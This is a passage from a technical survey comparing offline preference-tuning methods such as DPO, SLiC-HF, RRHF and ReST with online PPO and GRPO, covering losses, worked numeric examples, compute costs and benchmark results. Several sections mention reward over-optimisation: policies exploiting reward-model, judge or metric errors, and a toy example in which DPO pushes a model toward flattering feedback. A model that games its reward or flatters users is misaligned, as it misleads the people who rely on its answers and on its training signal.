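
Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov's team introduced, compares two responses to the same prompt. Both have the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. The standard reward-model loss depends only on that difference. Replacing each reward with its expression in terms of the policy turns the reward-model loss into a loss for the policy:

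$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big),\qquad h_\theta(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Training on human comparisons with this loss fits a reward model and its optimal policy in one step. The reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio $h_\theta$.

Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −45. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero, the predicted chance that people prefer the first response is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. After some updates, the policy's log-probabilities are −38 and −48. The log-ratios are now +2 and −3, and the implied rewards are +0.2 and −0.3, so the predicted chance rises to $\sigma(0.5)$, or 62%, and the loss falls to 0.47.

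The gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta$ times the probability that the policy assigns to the wrong ranking. In the example, that probability has fallen from 0.50 to 0.38, so the pair has less influence than before. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weight can cause the model to degenerate. The weight measures how wrong the policy's ranking is, whereas PPO's importance ratio measures how far the policy has moved from the one that generated the text.

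The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. If the policy gave the responses log-probabilities of −43 and −53, the log-ratios would be −3 and −8 and the loss would again be 0.47, although the preferred response would be only 5% as likely as at the start. The lost probability would move to other responses, which may not appear in the dataset. The loss also keeps falling as the gap widens, so repeated training on a pair with a single label keeps pushing the responses apart. Stored comparisons can therefore be overused, just like a PPO batch.

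DPO's outline also assumes that the data is somewhat fresh when training starts, since the reference model generates both responses in each pair beforehand. If another model generated them, Rafailov's team first fine-tunes the reference model on the preferred responses to bring it closer to the data.

### The same condition as a squared error

DPO learns from comparisons between responses. When a reward model or answer checker scores each response, a training program can directly measure how far the policy is from satisfying the condition and update the policy to reduce the squared error.

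Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, call their version AGRO, for Any-Generation Reward Optimization. It takes several responses to one prompt and computes for each

$$R(y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

At the optimum these numbers are all equal, so AGRO minimises their variance. It uses the average over the other responses in the group in place of the unknown constant. Tang and colleagues prove that the optimal policy is the only minimum if the responses come from any distribution that gives every possible response some probability.

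The two-response example shows why the source matters so much less here. Suppose the current policy writes the better response 80% of the time, which is above the optimum of 73%. Then $R$ is 1.53 for the better response and 1.92 for the worse one. If a fraction $q$ of the stored samples are the better response, AGRO's gradient on the logit, apart from a constant factor, is

$$q(1-q)\times(1.53-1.92).$$

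This is negative for any mixture that contains both responses, so training lowers the probability until it reaches 73%. If one response never appears, $q(1-q)$ is zero and the policy does not change. Fresh samples have $q=0.8$ and give −0.06, the true gradient of the penalised objective. Samples from the old policy, with $q=0.5$, give −0.10. With more than two responses, the mixture can also affect the path training takes, but not where it ends.

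Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment (APA) applies the idea to single tokens. Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, minimise

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}-\frac{A(s,a)}{\beta}\right)^2,$$

where $a$ is a token, $s$ is the text before it and $A$ is its advantage. APA uses fresh samples and keeps PPO's value model to estimate the advantages. It deals with the constant by assuming that $Z$ is close to 1, on the grounds that advantages average about zero and are small relative to $\beta$.

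Even a poor approximation of $\log Z$ would do little harm on fresh samples. The gradient of the squared loss is, up to a constant factor, the ordinary policy gradient with a KL penalty, and leaving out $\log Z$ only changes the baseline. That biases the gradient on stored samples but not on fresh ones. Although the condition behind APA's loss holds for every response, Zhu and colleagues found that APA did not work when they trained with it on a fixed dataset of dialogues. They attribute this to the dataset not covering the situations the new policy gets into, but the missing $\log Z$ may also have contributed.

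AGRO's offline results are better but limited. Tang's team trained Llama 3 8B on mathematics problems with an answer checker, using only responses from the starting model. The performance of the policy gradient without a KL penalty collapsed after repeated passes over this data, while AGRO reached higher peak performance than the policy gradient with a penalty. When the team replaced about half of each fresh batch with replayed responses, AGRO and the penalized policy gradient performed about equally. Neither experiment included PPO, and the team warns that learning can still become unstable when the data is far from the policy. AGRO's derivation would be the same with a learned reward model in place of the answer checker.

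### Ranking stored responses

Two other methods from 2023 don't use the closed-form optimum. They train the policy to give higher probabilities to better responses.

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, use the loss

$$\max\big(0,\;\delta-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

and add ordinary imitation of a good response to keep the policy close to its starting point. With $\delta=1$, a pair stops contributing once the preferred response is about 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one. The imitation term replaces the KL penalty, so no reference model has to stay in memory.

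RRHF ranks up to six responses at once by their average log-probability per token and also trains the model to imitate the best one. The responses can come from the model, another model or a person. In Yuan's main experiments, four came from the starting model and two from an existing dataset.

SLiC-HF has two variants. One trains directly on stored human comparisons and generates no summaries. The other generates eight summaries for each training post and ranks them with a separate model before training starts. Zhao and colleagues count about 800,000 generated summaries for this variant, nearly as many as the million in the PPO run they compare it with. But one fixed model writes them all, so they can be generated in parallel on as many processors as are available, while the PPO run had to stop for an update after every 512. Asynchronous PPO avoids part of this waiting without switching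 to an offline method.

### Training in rounds

Several methods fall between PPO, which constantly generates new data, and DPO, which uses a fixed dataset. They generate a large dataset, train on it for a while, and then generate another.

Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) alternates between two stages. In the Grow stage, the policy generates many responses to each prompt and a reward model scores them. In the Improve stage, the policy learns to imitate the responses that score above a threshold. The Improve stage repeats on the same data, each time with a higher threshold (such as 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95) and a lower learning rate. ReST therefore gets several rounds of training from the compute used for one round of generation.

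Training on an old batch without importance ratios makes a policy imitate that batch. ReST filters the batch by reward so that the policy imitates only the better responses. Each Improve step is a supervised problem with a fixed target, so the data remains valid as the policy moves toward that target. However, the target limits how far the policy can move. A policy that perfectly imitated the best 10% of its predecessor's responses would have a KL divergence of $\log 10$, or about 2.3, from its predecessor. Going much further requires either raising the reward threshold, which leaves less data, or generating a new batch.

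On German-to-English translation, the supervised model scored 70.9 on a scale of 0 to 100. One Grow stage followed by four Improve steps raised this to 77.8. With a second Grow stage, which doubled the total number of samples, ReST reached 83.1. The scores came from the same kind of reward model that filtered the training data, so they measure how well ReST optimised that reward more than they measure translation quality.

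RRHF also improved when Yuan's team repeated it in rounds. After training on stored responses, the model's average reward was close to the average for the best response to each prompt in its training data. The team then generated new responses with the trained model and trained again, which raised the model's average reward from −1.02 to −0.96. A third round raised it to −0.94.

Related methods differ mainly in the length of a round and the source of the reward. RAFT repeatedly samples a batch, keeps the high-scoring responses and fine-tunes on them, according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). *Beyond Human Data* (2023) applies a simplified ReST to mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. It reports that the method produces large gains for little compute relative to pre-training, but can overfit. *ReST-RL*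 (2025) uses responses sampled in advance to prepare the training set, then runs GRPO with new rollouts.

Online DPO has the shortest rounds. The current policy generates two responses to a prompt, a reward model picks the better one, and the policy takes a step on the DPO loss before generating more pairs. This again requires a reward model and continuous generation, so the main saving over PPO is the value model. Online DPO may still be useful because it tolerates stale data better. In Noukhovitch's experiments, it kept learning from rollouts so old that PPO had lost much of its performance.

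### Which savings come from stored data

Methods that replace PPO usually change several things at once. The next table separates the savings.

| Saving | Methods that make it | Does it require stored data? |
|---|---|---|
| No generation during training | DPO, SLiC-HF, RRHF, and ReST within a round | Yes |
| No value model | All of these, plus online DPO, GRPO and REINFORCE-style methods | No |
| No reward model | DPO and the direct variant of SLiC-HF | Yes, in the form of stored comparisons |
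| Less memory | SLiC-HF and ReST train with one model loaded, DPO with two, and online DPO and GRPO with three, against PPO's four | Partly |
| Less tuning | DPO and APA each have one main setting, the strength of the penalty | No, since APA uses fresh samples |

The memory row assumes a learned reward model and the usual reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as simpler to implement and more stable to train, which matters to a small team even when hardware cost is not a concern.

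The savings depend on whether they are measured in arithmetic or time. PPO with four models of equal size needs about $20N$ operations per token, where $N$ is the number of parameters in each model. DPO needs $6N$ to train the policy and $2N$ for the reference model. The following estimates apply to one pass over the same number of tokens, assuming that everything except generation takes time in proportion to its arithmetic.

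| Part of PPO | Share of arithmetic | Share of time if generation takes 50% | Share of time if generation takes 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| Value model | 40% | 22% | 9% |
| Reward model | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| Policy training and reference model, which DPO keeps | 40% | 22% | 9% |

DPO therefore saves about 60% of the computation, and two-thirds of that saving comes from the value model. It saves 78% to 91% of the time, mostly by avoiding generation. The argument against fresh rollouts is strong only when time, rather than computation, is scarce.

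REINFORCE-style methods are the simplest alternatives to PPO. One of them, RLOO, generates several responses to a prompt and subtracts from each reward the average reward of the others. If four responses score 3, 1, 1 and 1, the first has an advantage of 2 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.67. RLOO then updates the policy with an ordinary policy-gradient step. GRPO differs from RLOO mainly in keeping PPO's ratios and clipping.

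Both still train on text that the current policy, or one very close to it, has just written. Their success shows that a team can do without PPO's value model, not that stored data can replace fresh rollouts. Removing the value model also increases generation's share of the training time. If generation takes 60% of the time in PPO, an iteration becomes about 18% shorter and generation's share rises to 73%. A laboratory that switches from PPO to GRPO therefore still spends time on the step criticized as wasteful in the 2023 argument.

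### Measured savings and their baselines

*Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Hu, Tao and colleagues at NVIDIA, provides the clearest direct measurement of the compute saved by replacing PPO. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on 100,000 samples. The best offline method, conditional alignment, writes each stored response's reward into its prompt and trains the model to predict the response. At test time, the prompt specifies a high reward. Conditional alignment took 65 hours of A100 time, including data preparation, while PPO took 730, or 11 times as much. It scored about as well as PPO in their tests. A filtering method took only 27.5 hours, but GPT-4 scored its answers lower on average than the supervised model's.

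Only a factor of 2.5 out of that 11 can come from arithmetic, because conditional alignment needs $6N$ operations per token for training and $2N$ for scoring, compared with PPO's $20N$. The rest must come from slow generation and idle processors. Hu, Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their PPO system was not fully optimised and lacked asynchronous generation. They spread the four models over 12 machines, more than models of this size needed, to expose problems that would arise with larger ones. In the later OpenRLHF measurements, better software alone made PPO 1.8 to 2.3 times as fast as a tuned competitor. A similar improvement here would reduce the factor from 11 to between five and six.

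In one comparison, RRHF keeps the loss the same and changes only the source of the data. On eight A100s, sampling the responses in advance took 4 to 6 hours and training on them took another 4 to 6. Training with responses from the current model, refreshed every 32 steps, took about 30 hours. Avoiding online sampling made the whole process 2.5 to 4 times as fast. Yuan and colleagues point to the time lost switching between generation and training, which newer systems have reduced.

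The other measurements count different things.

| Source | What it measured | Alternative | Comparison | State of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu, Tao and colleagues | A100-hours | 65 | 730 for PPO | Partly optimised system |
| Yuan and colleagues | Hours on eight A100s, including sampling | 8–12 | 30 for RRHF with online sampling | Same method in both runs |
| Zhao and colleagues | Model weights in memory during training | One model | Four models for PPO | Published PPO summaries, not a new run |
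| Gulcehre and colleagues | Distinct samples | 16 million | 24 million for PPO | Set-up taken from earlier work |
| *ReST-RL* | Total GPU-hours, including sampling in advance | Lower in the long run | Plain GRPO | No PPO run |

ReST scored 77.8 against PPO's 71.6 with a third fewer samples. PPO's score was only 0.7 points above the supervised model's and slightly below the 71.9 that ReST reached by imitating all of its own samples, with no filtering by reward. This PPO run therefore barely used the reward model, which suggests a poor configuration more than a limit of the method. Gulcehre and colleagues observed that PPO quickly learned to exploit two other translation metrics, so it could clearly optimise a reward in this setting.

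The DPO paper compares methods mainly by quality, measured on one task as the reward reached at a given divergence from the reference model. Rafailov's team prepared the PPO baselines with uneven care. For the film-review test, they normalised the rewards, tuned PPO's settings and tried four divergence targets. For dialogue, they downloaded a PPO-trained model from someone else. They could not find a prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat the untuned base model, so they used the best of 128 sampled responses as a rough stand-in for PPO.

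That downloaded model came from the examples of trlX, an early open-source library for RLHF. The untuned PPO version in the film-review test also used trlX, and Yuan's and Zhu's teams both took their PPO settings from it. Three papers that reported PPO doing worse than a new method therefore relied partly on the same software and default settings, so their results should not count as three independent findings. In Zhu's tests, APA earned more reward than PPO from the same number of samples. When the team switched off PPO's adaptive KL penalty, which was on by default, PPO learned about as quickly as APA but drifted much further from its starting point.

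The reward comparisons depend on tuning, and the measured hours depend on software. The numbers of models and generated responses depend on neither, so the memory savings are the most reliable of these results.

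## What fresh samples add to the result

Training on stored responses saves time, but it improves efficiency only if the resulting policy is as good as one trained on fresh responses. In theory it can be, if the dataset contains every response that matters. Real datasets hold only a few responses to each prompt, and most comparisons since 2024 find that policies trained on them are worse than policies that keep generating new responses during training. The gap varies widely between studies, and occasional fresh batches close much of it.

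### Coverage

One explanation for the gap is coverage: how well the source of a dataset represents the responses a policy might write. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, define it with a ratio. A data source $\mu$ covers a policy $\pi$ with constant $C$ if

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\le C$$

for every prompt and response. If the policy writes some response 30% of the time and the data source wrote it 1% of the time, $C$ is at least 30.

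If the reference model wrote the dataset and the learned reward has an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ on responses of that kind, the gap to the best possible policy is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in both DPO and PPO-based RLHF. In DPO, the constant $C$ has to hold for every possible policy, because DPO does not measure how far the policy moves on responses outside the dataset. PPO measures the KL penalty on fresh samples, which keeps the policy near the reference model, so $C$ has to hold only for policies within a limited divergence of that model.

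There are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the rarest has a probability of at most $10^{-470}$, and DPO's constant is at least $10^{470}$. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\beta=0.05$, the optimal policy in PPO-based RLHF makes no response more than $e^{40}$, or about $2\times10^{17}$, times as likely as the reference model does. Both figures are far too large for a useful guarantee. The theorem supports an advantage for fresh samples but does not predict its size.

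### A falling loss and a worsening policy

Suppose a user asks for feedback on a flawed plan. The model can give a blunt, tactful or flattering answer. The true rewards of these answers are 1, 2 and −3, and the reference model gives them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The dataset contains only one comparison, in which a labeler preferred the tactful answer to the blunt one, so it has no data on the flattering answer.

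A single parameter $w$ softens the tone. It multiplies the probability of the tactful answer by $e^w$ and that of the flattering answer by $e^{2w}$, and the model then rescales all three probabilities to sum to 1. With $\beta=1$, the DPO loss is $\log(1+e^{-w})$, which keeps falling as $w$ rises.

| $e^w$ | Blunt | Tactful | Flattering | DPO loss | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.69 | 1.41 |
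| 1.55 | 38% | 59% | 4% | 0.50 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 7% | 66% | 27% | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.2% | 20% | 80% | 0.01 | −2.01 |

The average reward peaks at $e^w=1.55$. A policy gradient with accurate rewards and no KL penalty would stop there, because the flattering answer appears in about one sample in 27 and its low reward cancels the gain from more tact. DPO has no such signal, and its loss keeps falling past this point. More labels would help somewhat. If 73% of labelers preferred the tactful answer, as a one-point difference in reward implies, the loss would be lowest at $w=1$, where the flattering answer has a probability of 7.5% and the average reward is still slightly below its starting value.

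The example depends on two assumptions. First, the reward model must give the flattering answer a low score, even though the labelers never judged it, or PPO won't stop in time. Second, the unseen answer must share a parameter with the preferred one, which is why its probability rises. This kind of generalisation can also help. In a synthetic test with shared features, Song and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of the best response even though it was missing from the data. When they removed the shared features, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses, and those responses could be arbitrarily bad.

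*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports a similar failure in a language model. With a weak KL penalty, offline DPO lost the required output format on unfamiliar inputs. GRPO kept the format in every response even without a KL penalty, because each malformed answer immediately received a reward of −1.

Song's team also tested HyPO, which trains on the same stored comparisons as DPO but adds a KL penalty measured on fresh, unscored responses. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. Some of the benefit of fresh samples therefore comes from using them to measure how far the policy has drifted, which requires no reward model. HyPO still did worse than published PPO results.

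### DPO and PPO in 2024

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that any policy PPO can reach with a fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some policies that minimise this loss. They also compare the methods on dialogue, safety and programming.

| Task | Starting model | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
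| Dialogue, Llama 2 7B: score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety, Llama 2 7B: safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Introductory programming, Code Llama 34B: problems solved in five attempts | 38.6% | Not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Programming contests, Code Llama 34B: problems solved with ten submissions | 15.2% | 0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

In direct comparisons of the dialogue answers, GPT-4 preferred PPO's in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. On safety, iterative DPO, which generates and labels new responses between rounds, matched PPO's rate of safe answers, but its answers were much less helpful.

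PPO's margins on the programming tasks are less informative about RLHF because test cases supplied the rewards. The DPO policy that scored zero was also writing meaningless code, which suggests a failed run more than a typical one. PPO needed careful tuning too: with a batch size of 64 and none of the team's improvements, it solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, less than half as many as its starting model. Iterative DPO's poor results on code also show that newly generated responses do not account for all of PPO's advantage.

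Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller gap. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with DPO and with PPO on five preference datasets, using the same labels for both. Across 11 benchmarks, PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness.

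The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice between PPO and DPO. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before preference training. DPO on the best dataset, a synthetic one called UltraFeedback, beat PPO on each of the four other datasets used with PPO by at least 2.3 points.

PPO generates its own answers, so unlike training on stored comparisons, it can use prompts for which nobody has compared answers. When Ivison's team trained with prompts from a set of grade-school mathematics problems and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on such problems rose from 46% to 62%. Smaller reward models struggled with prompts unlike their training data, and adding more mathematics and code prompts to a general mixture did not improve overall performance.

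### The same loss on stored and fresh responses

DPO and PPO differ in more than their data, so comparing them does not show the effect of sampling alone. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated that effect by training offline and online policies with the same loss, IPO. IPO is a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between two log-ratios toward a fixed target. The offline policy learned from stored pairs of responses, and the online policy learned from pairs it had just generated. An 11-billion-parameter model was used in place of human judges. The policies and the preference model that labelled the online pairs had 770 million parameters each.

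On all four tasks (summarising, helpfulness, open-ended chat and harmlessness), the online policy usually performed better than the offline one at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and it reached a higher peak. The offline results came from many combinations of settings, while the online runs used only one, so tuning doesn't explain the gap.

Coverage doesn't fully explain the benefit of fresh samples either. Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training. The offline policy saw the same responses and labels, yet it improved little except on the chat task. Light shuffling did no harm, so the data only had to match the current policy roughly. Offline training on pairs written by the finished online policy, whose answers were better than the originals, also brought only a slight improvement. This is probably because IPO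 and DPO train a policy only on which of two responses is better, so comparing two excellent answers doesn't directly teach a weaker policy to write either one.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the generating model received the latest parameters. They trained separate Llama 3.1 8B models on mathematics, with an answer checker, and on chat, with a learned reward model. In the offline runs, the starting model wrote all the responses.

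| Training | Mathematics accuracy (MATH-500) | Chat win rate (AlpacaEval) | Chat score (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9% | Not reported | Not reported |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every update | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO, refreshed every update | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

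On mathematics, responses up to 100 updates old worked as well as fresh ones. This fits Noukhovitch's finding that online DPO tolerates stale data, and it supports training in rounds more than PPO's constant generation. The chat results are less clear, because refreshing the responses every 10 updates matched fresh data on one benchmark but not the other, and refreshing them every 100 updates was unstable.

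The chat experiment probably makes offline training look weaker than it is. It used only 1,000 prompts for 1,500 updates, and each pass through them took 32 updates, so the full offline run went over the same responses about 47 times. Selecting the best checkpoint would have limited the damage from this repetition, but offline training might have done considerably better with a larger stored dataset.

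The source of the data also seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm. *Humanline* (2025) notes that PPO performs about as well as offline DPO when it trains on a fixed dataset, and that online methods can reach higher performance.

### When a model's own answers are poor training data

Fresh responses are useful only if the model can write something worth preferring. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using either the dataset's responses or each model's own. The same preference model labelled both sets. The scores are length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates.

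| Model | Start | One round on stored responses | One round on its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion parameters | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Zephyr's own responses became useful after a first round of training on stored data. A second round on its own responses raised the win rate to 33.3%, while a second round on stored data reached only 23.8%. Sun and colleagues propose that varied responses help most early in training and high-quality responses help most later. Llama 3 8B Instruct had already been through extensive preference training and was in the later stage from the start.

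Three models are not enough to establish two distinct stages, and Phi-2 barely changed under any treatment. But the Zephyr result suggests that training could use less compute by starting with stored comparisons and generating new samples once the policy is good enough to benefit from them. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes the same limit: training on current responses reveals ranking errors that a fixed dataset does not reveal, but what the model can write still limits what it can learn.

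### Recovering a policy from saved rollouts

Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, offer the best evidence that stored data can teach the same behaviour. They saved the rollouts from 1,000 steps of online reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, then trained a new copy of the starting model on them.

Repeating the original updates with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model reduced its accuracy on mathematics to nearly zero by step 100. Capping the importance ratios delayed the failure until about step 600. The failure occurs because the baseline no longer cancels out on old samples. Part of the gradient pulls the new policy toward the successful responses, while the baseline pushes it away from the policy that generated them, and any small difference between the two policies grows.

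The team tested plain imitation by making one supervised update on each saved batch, in the original order, without using the rewards or separating right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy stayed close to that of the online run throughout training, with an average gap of 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points across four benchmarks. In several settings, training repeatedly on just the last batch, which held 0.1% of the rollouts, nearly recovered the final model's performance. A smaller model needed the last 50 batches to do the same.

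The order of the batches mattered because imitation moves the policy toward whichever model generated the current batch. With the batches reversed, accuracy rose from 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, then fell back to about 57% as the rollouts got worse.

The online run still needed rewards to find the better responses, but imitating those responses afterward is easy. Stored data can therefore replace PPO's samples when an earlier run or a stronger model has already found good responses. This makes saved rollouts more valuable than one would expect from PPO, which discards them. The result comes from small models on tasks with checkable answers, but it should carry over to RLHF because the imitation step uses no rewards. The new policy would also copy any exploitation of the reward model in the stored responses.

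### Forgetting

Training on a new task can damage abilities that a model already has. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that online reinforcement learning caused less of this forgetting than supervised fine-tuning when both reached similar performance on the new task. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. Online training reweights responses that the model already writes, so it tends to stay close to the original model, while training on stored responses from another source can require a larger change. In a small image-classification experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fresh samples are therefore one way to limit forgetting, because they help keep the divergence small.

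Fresh samples do not protect abilities that the prompts and rewards leave out. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained with online DPO on chat alone, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and mathematics together raised it to 57.3%.

### Feedback on every token

PPO uses a lot of compute on fresh samples, partly because the reward model gives each response only one score. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) describes a method that gets more from each sample. The student model writes the response, and a stronger teacher model grades each token by the probability it assigns to that token. The student therefore practises recovering from its own mistakes, which it never does in ordinary distillation, where it imitates text written by the teacher.

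If the student gave a token a probability of 0.40 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the logarithm of their ratio is 3.7, and training strongly lowers the token's probability. Where the two agree, training changes little. The student therefore learns where its reasoning went wrong in a 1,000-token answer, instead of getting one bad score for the whole text.

On-policy distillation can take more computation per token than PPO. For a student with $N$ parameters and a teacher with $10N$, it takes about $2N$ operations per token for generation, $20N$ for the teacher's pass and $6N$ for training. The total is $28N$, compared with $20N$ for PPO with four models of the student's size. Any saving must therefore come from needing fewer rollouts, and it can be large. According to the Qwen3 technical report (2025), reinforcement learning took an 8-billion-parameter model from 55.0% to 67.6% on a mathematics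 competition in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation from the same starting point reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours. This comparison assumes that the stronger teacher already exists.

Lambert says that several 2026 models, including DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, use a multi-teacher form of on-policy distillation that MiMo-V2-Flash introduced. Developers train a specialist for each domain, usually with reinforcement learning, and then distil all the specialists into one student on the student's own responses. They still generate fresh samples instead of saving compute with stored data, and they improve the feedback on each sample.

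### Human labels and the ageing reward model

PPO can work with few human labels only while the reward model stays accurate, but each update moves the policy further from the responses that people judged. In Tang's experiments, the preference model became less accurate as the online policy drifted from the data that model was trained on.

Selecting responses for high reward-model scores also selects for errors in their favour, which can lead to over-optimisation. Suppose a score is the response's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with equal variance. A response that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point better in expectation, but it is still better. True quality falls only when optimisation leads the policy to responses on which the errors are larger than usual, such as the run-together summaries that Huang's team saw. In Tang's runs, true performance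 rose and then fell as the policy diverged from the starting model.

Offline policies showed the same rise and fall. DPO's implicit reward can be just as wrong about responses outside the dataset. In a PPO run, researchers can read the strange responses as they appear, but an offline run generates no responses, and its loss may look excellent while the policy gets worse. Sampling a few hundred answers at each checkpoint would take little compute and expose the problem, but it would not supply the labels needed to fix it.

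*Ultra-DPO* (2026) points out that online DPO inherits the bias of RLHF, because a reward model labelling the policy's new responses can still make errors on them.

The direct remedy is to collect new human comparisons of the current policy's answers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic describe updating their preference models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback. Meta did much the same for *Llama 2* (2023), gathering more than a million comparisons in weekly batches and using recent versions of the model to write the responses. Its researchers warned that the reward model's accuracy could degrade quickly without comparisons of these newer responses. Collecting them takes more human labour as well as more compute.

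Developers now automate much of the judging. Lambert describes current practice as many rounds in which the model writes new responses, a reward model or a language-model judge scores them, and DPO, PPO or imitation of the best answers updates the policy. An automated judge is cheap to run on new responses, but the policy can learn to exploit its errors too. Researchers can also get more out of each human label by choosing carefully which responses to label. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) selects response pairs for labelling by their expected effect on the final policy.

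### Quality for the same money

A team with a good dataset and few GPUs may still do better with offline training, since a better dataset or starting model can help more than online training. In Ivison's experiments, switching from DPO to PPO on UltraFeedback raised the average score from 61.0 to 62.2, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised it to 62.8. A newer 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached 64.1 with DPO alone.

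*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) recommends DPO when the preference data is varied and high-quality, and PPO when coverage is limited and the budget allows four to eight times the training cost. There is also a strong case for stored data when each rollout is slow. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains a research agent with DPO on about 21,000 stored pairs to avoid the expense of online interaction. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which presents an open model, tests offline DPO, online DPO and combinations of the two.

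None of the main comparisons set out to give online and offline training the same total compute.

| Comparison | What it held equal | What it left unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Starting models and, for dialogue and safety, the original comparisons | Compute and tuning |
| Ivison and colleagues | Starting model and human or synthetic labels | PPO's reward model and extra generation |
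| Tang and colleagues | Loss, original labels and divergence from the start | Compute |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Starting model, prompts and source of rewards | Generation |

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) does compare methods at matched GPU-hours, but all of them generate new responses in rounds.

Tang's study comes closest, though not by design. Some of its offline runs lasted 20,000 steps, compared with 4,000 for the online runs. At $12N$ operations per token online and $8N$ offline, the long offline runs did about 3.3 times as much arithmetic as the online runs. If generation took 80% of the online time, the long offline runs took about four-fifths as long as the online runs, and if it took 50%, they took about twice as long. These estimates leave out training the preference model. The online policies still reached higher peak quality, so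 additional offline steps did not make up the difference.

Extra compute is hard to use in offline training without more comparisons or a larger model. When Song's team trained DPO for five passes over the same comparisons, the policy drifted much further from the reference model than HyPO's did. PPO can use the same compute to generate new responses and keep improving the policy as long as the reward model remains reliable. The choice between them therefore depends on whether compute or useful labels run out first.
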